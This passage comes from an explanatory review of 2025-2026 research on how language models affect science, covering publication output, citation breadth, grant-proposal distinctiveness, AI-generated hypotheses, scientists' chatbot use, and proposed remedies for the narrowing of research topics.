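Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that authors with growing output are more likely to be flagged, so part of this rise may be an artefact. The gains were largest where help with English should matter most, which supports a real effect. On arXiv, output rose by 43.0% among authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia and by 23.7% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. On SSRN, the figures were 88.9% and 46.2%. The artefact alone would produce this pattern only if output was already rising faster in Asia, or if the detector flagged Asian authors' abstracts more readily.

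More manuscripts don't necessarily mean more good research. Among preprints without signs of language model use, those in more complex language were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among preprints with such signs, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Polished writing no longer seems to be a rough sign of careful work.

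### Do chatbots broaden what scientists read?

Kusumegi and colleagues also conclude that language models lead scientists to more diverse literature, which seems to conflict with the narrowing reported in the *Nature* study.

Part of the researchers' evidence comes from Microsoft's addition of a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Using records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, they compared visitors who arrived from Bing with those who arrived from Google, before and after that date. After the change, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often. The documents they opened were 0.18 years newer at the median and had fewer citations. This is fairly good evidence, because individual scientists didn't choose when the chatbot arrived. However, the chatbot may have drawn new people to Bing who already had different reading habits.

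The researchers also found that authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books after adopting a language model, although the effect was not clear on SSRN. The works they cited were 0.379 years newer on average and had 2.34% less citation impact. CEP's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) adds that the team evaluated only citations it could confirm as real, so these figures exclude references that a chatbot invented.

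The lower citation impact could result from age alone. By a separate calculation, if a typical reference is eight years old and has gained citations at a steady rate, one that is 0.379 years younger would have about 5% fewer citations, which is twice the observed difference. The main article describes no adjustment for age. Among works of the same age, adopters might even be choosing slightly more popular ones.

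Younger references are not a sign of breadth either. In Evans's 2008 study of online journals, they went with more concentrated citations.

Even if each scientist reads more widely, scientists as a group may draw on fewer works. Suppose ten scientists each cite five works that none of the others cite, for a total of 50. If a chatbot then leads them all to cite the same ten works, including more books and fewer classics, each scientist cites twice as many works, but the group cites 10 instead of 50. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the format, age and popularity of the cited works, and none of these measures would reveal that the group's reading had narrowed.

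So the citation results make a large shift towards famous papers unlikely, but they are weak evidence of broadening. They are also compatible with the *Nature* study, which measured the subjects of papers, not the works they cite.

### Grant proposals

Scientists usually need a grant before they can begin a project, so any narrowing of proposals would appear later in published papers. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, published in *PNAS* in August 2026, Qian, Wen and colleagues studied applications to two US agencies. These were the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of basic research, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research.

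Rejected proposals are normally confidential, but two large universities gave the researchers all their applications for grants starting between 2021 and 2025, about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. The researchers added the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards. NSF, one of the two agencies studied, funded the work.

To detect AI use, Qian and colleagues treated abstracts from 2021 as human writing. They had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand it again, then counted how often each word appeared in the sentences of the two versions. If a word appears in a share *p* of human sentences and a share *q* of rewritten ones, and a fraction α of the sentences in a new text came from a language model, the word should appear in this share of them:

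(1 − α)*p* + α*q*

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of rewritten ones. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a batch of new abstracts, α is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%. The researchers used many words together and chose the α that made the observed sentences most probable.

The estimates rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts formed two groups, one with α near zero and the other with α around 10 to 15%, or about two sentences in a 15-sentence abstract. *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* (Dolan, 2026) reports the same patterns with Claude, Gemini and Llama. An estimate from so few sentences is imprecise, but such random errors would usually hide a relationship rather than create one.

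Next, the researchers measured each abstract's distinctiveness, defined as its average cosine distance, using SPECTER2 embeddings, from the abstracts the same agency had funded the year before. They ranked the results from 0 to 100 within each agency and year. They compared each scientist's proposals and awards with others by the same scientist, so permanent differences between bold and cautious people can't explain the result. An NSF award with high AI use (the 75th percentile) ranked about 5 points lower than one with low use (the 25th percentile). For NIH awards the difference was about 4 points. The confidential proposals showed the same tendency at both agencies.

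Qian and colleagues call this evidence of "idea homogenization", and a 2026 Times Higher Education headline, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*, states it as cause and effect. There are three reasons for caution.

A scientist may use a chatbot to write a routine grant renewal but write a more unusual proposal without one. In that case, the choice of project affects whether the scientist uses AI, not the reverse.

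The embedding also depends on wording. A language model tends to replace unusual phrases with standard ones, which could move an abstract towards the centre even if the planned experiments didn't change. The researchers could test this by measuring whether GPT-3.5's rewriting moved the 2021 abstracts closer to funded work, since the ideas in both versions should be the same. The checks in their preprint don't include this comparison.

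Ranking proposals within each year also hides any trend across years, because the average rank is always about 50, even if every proposal has become more conventional. The study shows that abstracts with more AI text are more typical than others from the same year, but not that proposals as a whole have become more alike. Plotting the unranked distances by year would help show whether they have.

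### The difference between NIH and NSF

The advantages for applicants appeared only at NIH. The table compares grants with high and low AI use, again at the 75th and 25th percentiles.

| | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning funding | About 4 percentage points higher | No clear difference |
| Publications from funded grants | About 5% more | No clear difference |

Most of the extra NIH publications were not highly cited. When the researchers counted only papers in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, the difference was no longer clear. They had at most about three years of publications for each grant, so important results may still appear.

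Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may favour incremental projects that are ready to carry out, and that NSF grants often produce software, datasets or training instead of papers. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that the difference between the agencies remained when the team looked only at biomedical research, so subject alone does not explain it.

For funding decisions, however, sample size may explain part of the difference. With 1,600 proposals instead of 4,100, the margin of error for NSF would be about 1.6 times as wide, according to a separate calculation that assumes the samples are otherwise alike. A real advantage of 4 points at NSF could easily have gone undetected. Sample size is less likely to explain the difference in publications, where the two samples were closer in size.

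The pattern at NIH resembles the one in the *Nature* study, with a modest gain for individual scientists and less distinctive work. But the 5% gain in publications is far smaller than the increases Kusumegi and colleagues found for preprints. Qian and colleagues suggest that language models speed up writing more than research, which still depends on collecting data and running experiments.

### Ideas from language models

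Polished wording is less of a problem when a model has to supply the idea itself. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge ideas supplied by a model. Evans co-wrote both this paper and the *Nature* study, so the two are not independent.

The researchers began with 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, its background and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers gave only the puzzle and background to 26 other models, which proposed hypotheses. They then asked each paper's author to rate five of these proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the author's own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers.

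Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, and their hypotheses clustered closely together. The other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their hypotheses were more varied, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between these and the human authors' hypotheses. Other embedding models gave similar results.

This suggests that some of the sameness in earlier AI output came from the limitations of particular models and may not appear in later ones. But a person had already chosen every puzzle. If scientists asked the same models which puzzles to work on, the answers could be much more alike, and this experiment would not detect it.

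All the models also rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which is a prediction that something has no effect, such as that a drug does not lower blood pressure. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did. The authors may have had the advantage of seeing early results, but the gap remained when models received a paper's full introduction or could search the web. A field that never tests for the absence of an effect will be slow to abandon ideas that don't work, even if it covers many topics.

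The ratings also show how scientists might narrow a varied set of ideas. Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as much on its probability of being true as on its novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues suggest that these preferences could explain how AI can produce varied ideas while the research that uses it covers less ground.

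Respondents knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so they may have rated them differently from a colleague's suggestions. They also stated only what they would be willing to pursue, and nobody has checked what they went on to do.

Asking AI to choose among the ideas doesn't look like a solution yet. When Bao and colleagues had language models rate hypotheses, the ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' (0.35 at most). On average, DeepSeek-R1 rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the human ones (7.30 versus 6.20 out of 9), as did Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.67 versus 4.36). Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

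### Medicine and social science after ChatGPT

Bao and colleagues also examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They counted abstracts without a null statement, which is a claim that there is no effect, difference or relationship. Over the whole period, these made up 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science. The share had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but rose sharply afterwards in both fields, especially medicine.

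They then measured the breadth of each field in each year as the average distance of all its papers, including those that did not use AI, from the field's centre. This comes closer than the 4.63% figure to testing whether science itself is narrowing. A single unusual paper barely changes this average, unlike knowledge extent. In medicine, the average distance briefly grew and then shrank after 2022. The centres of both fields also moved away from their 2010 positions faster than before. The paper's abstract reports a contraction without naming a field, but the results describe one only for medicine.

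The timing is consistent with an effect of generative AI, and medicine had more AI papers than social science. But two fields are too few to establish a link, and medicine had just been through a pandemic, during which huge numbers of researchers moved into one subject and then left it.

Chatbots may also have made abstracts sound more alike. To test whether this affected null statements, Bao and colleagues had a language model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the share of null statements did not change. They do not report whether polishing changed the distances. If polishing pulls abstracts towards the centre, medicine could appear to contract without any change in what researchers study.

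### What scientists ask AI to do

Companies that run chatbots can see how scientists use them long before any paper appears. In *Science at the Frontier* (November 2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Shan and Chatterji list OpenAI as an affiliation, and Liao is a paid contractor for the company. The scientists belonged to an OpenAI programme that gives researchers free access, described in the company's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), so they wanted to use AI and are probably not typical scientists.

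Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. But 68% of the scientists had also used the tools to explore or refine research ideas, which the researchers defined as sending at least three such messages. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, gives the breakdown of the messages about ideas:

| What the scientist did | Share of messages about ideas |
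|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea | About 36% |
| Supplied a specific question to work on | About 35% |
| Asked ChatGPT to propose research questions | About 23% |
| Unclassified | About 6% |

So in most of these messages, the scientist already had a question or an idea. The 23% matter most for narrowing, because many scientists could be receiving similar suggestions from the same few models. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, raised this concern, warning that research could concentrate on the same popular topics. Liao said it was still unknown how many AI ideas end up in papers. The figures also depend on an automatic classifier, because OpenAI's team did not read the messages, to protect users' privacy.

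Google published a broader report in September 2026. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Most authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, and others belong to MIT FutureTech, a research group. Like OpenAI, Google sells the tools it studied.

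The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on research. They also reported getting more insights from other fields, which would broaden their work, but leaning towards safer questions, which would narrow it. These are impressions, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Still, a company that sells AI has little reason to exaggerate a shift towards safer questions.

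About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI can suggest a hypothesis in seconds, but growing cells or recruiting patients takes as long as before. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to experiments and checking.

A growing backlog could narrow research even if AI's ideas are as varied as people's. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a year, eight familiar and two unusual, and can test all ten. With AI it has 20 ideas, 16 familiar and four unusual, but it can still test only ten. If its scientists start with the ideas most likely to work, as the ratings collected by Bao and colleagues suggest they might, they may test ten familiar ideas and no unusual ones. Unusual ideas would still make up 20% of the total, but their share of experiments would fall from 20% to zero.

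This combines findings from two separate surveys, and no study has followed laboratories to see whether it happens. The effect would also reverse if AI or automation made experiments cheaper, because the same laboratory could afford to test the unusual ideas again.

### Two discoveries from 2026

Single discoveries can test whether AI still depends on plentiful data, though they can't show its usual effect on science. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day after the models found the proof.

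The proof is in mathematics, which Hao and colleagues excluded, and it didn't require a large set of measurements, so their explanation for why AI use is concentrated on certain topics doesn't cover it. Mathematics may instead suit AI because a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. If so, AI could draw researchers towards questions with checkable answers, including some with very little data. But the proof still fits Hao and colleagues' view that AI is better at solving known problems than at finding new ones, because mathematicians had posed the question 35 years earlier.

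The other discovery fits the data explanation well. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team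 could not access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

If Mestre is right about the overlap, two groups did much the same work without building on each other's results, the pattern Hao and colleagues call a "lonely crowd". A citation measure would not have detected the overlap, because the Copenhagen team had not yet published anything to cite.

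## How did other scientists respond, and what remedies are proposed?

### Scientists who share the concern

Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks scientists are choosing problems to suit AI. "When you have a hammer, you go around looking for nails," he told Riddle. His example is AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind system that predicts how DNA sequences affect gene regulation. He found interpreting its predictions more trouble than it was worth, although he calls AlphaFold "a real breakthrough". Žiga Avsec of Google DeepMind replied that AlphaGenome could help scientists find the variants behind rare genetic diseases and design new treatments. This dispute is about the usefulness of one program, so it is weak evidence about the range of topics scientists study.

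In the same report, Evans said he now regards this use of AI as an obstacle to new research on climate change, global public health, water scarcity, food insecurity and rare diseases. That claim goes beyond his data, because the study did not test whether any of these subjects had lost researchers and it left out environmental science.

*Nature* later published an opinion article on the subject by a professor at Nanjing Medical University. Blizovsky (2026), in *יותר מאמרים, פחות רעיונות?* (Hebrew for "More papers, fewer ideas?"), reports that the professor sees two possible outcomes. One is a renaissance in which AI lets scientists work across fields, because it can quickly do work that used to take large teams with several kinds of expertise. The other is a "diffuse monoculture", in which laboratories worldwide use the same tools to produce similar research. The professor thinks the outcome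 depends on whether universities reward originality or mainly speed and output.

If a hundred laboratories in thirty countries all ask the same model which gene to study next, they may behave more like one source of ideas than a hundred, and they could share the model's mistakes. This diffuse monoculture would be hard to notice from inside because the laboratories would still look independent. Messeri and Crockett, who warned of "monocultures of knowing" in 2024, told Scientific American about a second kind, the monoculture of the knower, in which AI tools replace human thinkers, leaving a single standpoint on every problem. People with different backgrounds are more likely to spot a false assumption, so losing them could harm science even if the number of topics stayed the same.

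In *AI won't fix a broken system* (2026), Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist and journalist at New York University, blames the reward system more than the technology. He argues that scientists depend on grants that most applicants don't get. Only about 19% of applications to UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, succeed. Universities judge scientists by papers, grants and citations, which are easy to count. Scientists with one chance to succeed before a tenure review can't risk spending years on an uncertain idea, so they choose safe projects, and AI lets them finish more of these.

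He also cites figures on bureaucracy and the pressure for quick results, which faster tools don't fix. According to Mike Lauer, a former NIH official, American scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration and are 45 on average when they win their first major independent grant. In a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center, 69% of scientists in a large American association said that projects expected to give quick results had too much influence on the direction of research.

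Requarth convincingly explains why scientists would use AI for safe projects. But incentives alone can't explain the gap in breadth that the study found, because scientists who don't use AI work under the same reward system. For incentives to produce the gap, AI would also have to change which projects are safe, for example by making well-measured problems much quicker to finish. If it does, reforming the incentives could reduce the narrowing without anyone giving up AI.

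### Scientists who expect AI to broaden research

The most ambitious predictions come from leaders of companies that sell AI. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on a coming "golden era for scientific discovery" and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The MIT group describes itself as "cautiously ambivalent". Neither prediction is about the breadth of research, and a field could advance very fast on only a few topics.

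A better argument for broadening starts from what economists call the burden of knowledge. As a science accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn, so they train for longer, specialise more narrowly and depend more on collaborators. If a chatbot can explain an unfamiliar method in an afternoon, a chemist might be able to work on a question in geology without a second doctorate. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* presents this as a hypothesis, but its comparison of subfields found no sign that papers had become broader where AI use was high.

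*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* found that AI papers score higher for novelty as well as citations, and that the results depend on how scientists use AI. Papers that adapt AI to a scientific field did well on both new subject matter and citations. Its authors think adapting AI in this way can change a field's concepts, while importing a finished tool may not. They also suggest that AI could let more people generate ideas by lowering the skills required. These findings are compatible with the *Nature* study, because papers can each contain something new and still cover similar topics.

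AI could also broaden research by freeing time. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that it saves them nearly seven hours a week. By a separate calculation, that would come to about 320 hours over 46 working weeks, or eight full-time weeks a year, which is enough to learn a new technique or try a risky experiment. However, Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's outputs. Hall adds that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users.

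Many scientists who use these tools are optimistic about them. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their most common reason was that they could finish research tasks faster, but working faster would help scientists do more of the same work as easily as it would help them start something new.

### Doubts about the narrowing

Other researchers doubt that the gap the study found means science has lost anything. Castro-Torres and colleagues think AI has simply not yet spread beyond the topics where it fits best. Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign that science as a whole had changed after 2022.

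In *LLMs and the work of science* (2026), Sean Bresnahan objects to judging research by whether it used AI, because that tells him very little about whether the research is good. He would rather know what the scientists tested, whether the evidence supports their conclusions and whether others can reproduce the work. He also points out that paper counts and journal prestige were poor measures of scientific contribution long before chatbots. His argument is about quality, so it doesn't contradict the study's finding about the breadth of research, but it weakens any inference that AI papers are worse because they cluster.

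### How the press reported the study

News reports often presented the study's associations as effects of AI. The University of Chicago announced that AI adoption "shrinks the volume of scientific topics studied overall by 4.63%", but that figure is the gap between AI papers and other papers, not a change in the overall range of topics. The university also said that AI reduces "engagement between scientists" by 22%, although that figure comes from citations between papers.

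According to Slashdot's *AI Boosts Research Careers But Flattens Scientific Discovery*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, the papers that AI helped to produce were "on average, less useful". The study did not measure usefulness. Its closest measure was citations, and AI papers received more of those.

Scimex's headline, *AI tools help scientists' careers advance at the expense of scientific exploration*, is causal, but the text below it more carefully describes AI as "linked to career success". Chemistry World's headline, *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress*, is cautious about the harm to science but not about the benefit to scientists. If anything, the benefit needs more caution, because selection effects probably also account for most of the career gap.

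### AI that looks for surprises

Evans does not want scientists to stop using AI. He and his co-authors propose changing the tools, and Physics World quotes their call for systems that "expand not only cognitive capacity but also sensory and experimental capacity". Most current tools analyse existing data. The authors want AI to help scientists gather new kinds of data from places they could not reach before.

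The second proposed change is to tune AI to look for surprises. The University of Chicago suggests using models that predict well to find results that contradict their predictions. Suppose a model predicts the melting points of 10,000 compounds and is badly wrong about 12 of them. A scientist who wants a more accurate model might treat the 12 as errors to reduce, but a system tuned to look for surprises would list them first for further study, because they might reveal something that current theory leaves out.

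Researchers have already built and tested a system of this kind. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, gave a language model a dataset but no research question. The model proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs a program to test it on the data. To measure surprise, the researchers ask the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true before the test, and *n* times again after showing it the result. If it answers "true" *k* times before and *j* times after, its average belief is

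before: (1 + *k*) / (2 + *n*)

after: (1 + *k* + *j*) / (2 + 2*n*)

The result counts as a surprise if the belief crosses 0.5. Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test, which gives a belief of 0.75. If it answers "true" once out of 10 after the test, its belief falls to 10/22, or 0.45, and the result is a surprise. If it answers "true" four times, the belief falls only to 0.59, so the result isn't a surprise.

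The system then has to decide which line of research to continue. Each new hypothesis builds on earlier ones, so the hypotheses form a tree, and the system scores each branch by

share of surprises so far + *C* × √(2 ln *N* / *m*)

where *m* is the number of visits to the branch, *N* is the number of visits to the branch above it and *C* sets how much the system values exploring. Take *C* = 1 and *N* = 45. A branch with 10 surprises in 40 visits scores about 0.69, while one with 1 surprise in 5 visits scores about 1.43. The system chooses the second, even though its record is slightly worse, because it has barely been explored. A scientist who needs a publishable result this year would be more likely to choose the first.

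Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprising results than other search strategies that used the same language model. Experts judged more than 500 hypotheses, and 67% of the results that counted as surprising for the model also surprised the experts.

This shows that a system can search for surprises, and that experts often find the same results surprising. It is much weaker evidence that such systems would broaden science. The system used 21 existing datasets and did no laboratory work, so it could explore familiar data more widely but could not study a subject without data. The researchers also did not follow up the surprises to see whether they led anywhere.

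Surprising results are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose a test confirms 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. If half of all hypotheses are true, 94% of the confirmed ones will be true. If only one in 20 is true, as might be the case for very surprising ideas, the figure falls to 46%. A laboratory that used such a system would have to spend more on replication.

Another approach is to train AI to judge ideas as scientists do. Bao and colleagues, whose survey also appeared as *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), used the scientists' ratings to train a fairly small language model, which then predicted such ratings up to 27% better than leading models. But those scientists preferred probable ideas to novel ones, so a model that accurately learned their preferences would probably favour safe ideas too and could worsen the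 narrowing that Evans wants to prevent.

Evans and Xu have also tried to include AI in scientific debate. At a conference they hosted in Beijing in November 2025, two "digital scientists" built with OmniScientist joined a panel with the Nobel laureates Arieh Warshel and Thomas Sargent. The AI systems struggled to keep up, and Xu told Brown that it "did not go as well as I would want it to". Evans partly blames the sound system. He thinks developers will have to build curiosity, different perspectives and disagreement into such systems, or they will crowd onto the same problems as the people who use AI now.

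The proposal to extend experiments faces practical limits. James Zou, who develops AI for biomedical research at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far handle only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. If only rich institutions can afford these laboratories, they may widen the range of experiments but leave fewer people choosing which ones to run.

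### Different advice for different laboratories

A monoculture could also form if an AI tool gives everyone the same advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a computer simulation to compare ways of preventing this.

In their model, each research team chooses between two options in each of several decisions, such as which animal to test a drug on or which program to analyse the data with. The value of one decision can depend on others. Each team is expert in only some of the decisions. In each round, a team can try changing a decision within its expertise, copy a more successful team, or consult an AI tool that covers only the computational decisions.

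An invented example with two decisions shows how uniform advice can trap a team. The numbers are the quality of the results.

| | Mice | Rats |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Program B | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Suppose most teams work with mice, so the AI recommends program A to everyone. A team that uses program B with mice follows the advice and improves from 0.4 to 0.6. It is now stuck, because changing either the program or the animal alone would make its results worse. Without the advice, it might have switched to rats first and reached 0.9. If every team follows the advice, nobody may discover the best combination.

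Fazelpour and colleagues found that uniform advice helped only when teams could make computational decisions largely separately from their other decisions and used AI in moderation. Otherwise, teams settled too early on similar methods and did worse in the long run. The researchers then tried two remedies. Randomised advice, which picks from several of the best solutions instead of always recommending the top one, helped only with problems where the decisions could be separated in this way. Personalised advice, which takes each team's other decisions into account, helped with a wider range of problems. In the example, it would steer a team that already works with rats towards program B.

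This remedy requires the AI to know what each team is doing. Scientists would need to record details they now often leave unwritten, such as how a laboratory handles its animals or why patients stop taking a drug, and would need shared standards for doing so. The evidence is also limited to a simulation with random problems, which shows how the remedy could work but not how often real problems have the structure that makes it necessary.

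### Funding data where there is little

If scientists choose topics because data on them are plentiful, funders could pay for data on other topics. Evans told Brown that funding could support data collection and areas of science that AI cannot yet easily optimise. He added that it would be "tragic" to exclude scientists who don't use AI, because they work on a wider set of problems.

This proposal has the best evidence of any here, though that evidence is indirect. Cheaper satellite images led to more varied research, and the public archive of protein structures made AlphaFold possible, which seems to have moved biologists towards neglected proteins. But an experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues showed that information about one mediocre option can draw people away from better ones. Surveying a whole class of proteins or a whole region is therefore probably safer than building a large dataset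 on one promising case, though it is slow and expensive. Biologists spent five decades on the protein archive, and nobody knew in advance that it would be so useful.

Funders seem to be moving in the other direction. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports that money is flowing to AI-driven research while funding for other research is under threat. It cites the Genesis Mission, a US government initiative to speed up discovery with AI. According to Hall, NSF issued a memo in September 2026 that made AI a research priority because it will "transform" the questions scientists can answer. NSF also helped fund Evans's work on the *Nature* study. It is unclear whether any funder, academy or government has used the study in a decision.

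More money for AI need not narrow science. The effect would depend on whether the money pays for new measurements or mainly for more analysis of existing ones. The essay recommends a deliberate approach to using AI in research, and this funding choice would be one sensible place to start.

### Changing what scientists are rewarded for

Data won't help much if taking risks still threatens scientists' careers. Funders could reserve money for unusual questions, which would address the incentives that Requarth describes. A funder can bear risks that an individual scientist can't. A scientist who has one grant before a tenure review and picks a project with a 10% chance of success will probably fail, but a funder that backs 30 such projects has a 96% chance of at least one success if the projects succeed or fail independently.

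About 27 of the 30 projects would fail, and the scientists who ran them would still need jobs, so the grants would have to come with some protection, such as longer contracts. Funders would also have to recognise unusual questions. If they used an automatic measure, such as distance from earlier abstracts, applicants could ask a chatbot to make an ordinary project sound strange. The studies of AI in science discussed here give no direct evidence that such grants reduce crowding.

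Universities could also target the same incentives by no longer counting papers when they hire and promote. This has become more urgent because, as Bresnahan notes, fluent writing can now hide weak reasoning. If committees read a few of each applicant's papers closely, publishing many similar ones would help applicants less. But reading three papers from each of 100 applicants, at two hours a paper, would take a committee 600 hours, while counting papers takes minutes.

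Having AI do the reading would save time but might defeat the purpose. An article in Science Media Centre Spain's *Science with AI* claims that AI systems now carry out more than half of all peer reviews and tend to reject innovative ideas. That figure seems high and the article is a commentary, but the claim about innovative ideas fits the weak agreement that Bao and colleagues found between language models and scientists. Paying human reviewers, which Bresnahan discusses, would cost more, but it would leave the judgement to people who can be asked to explain it.
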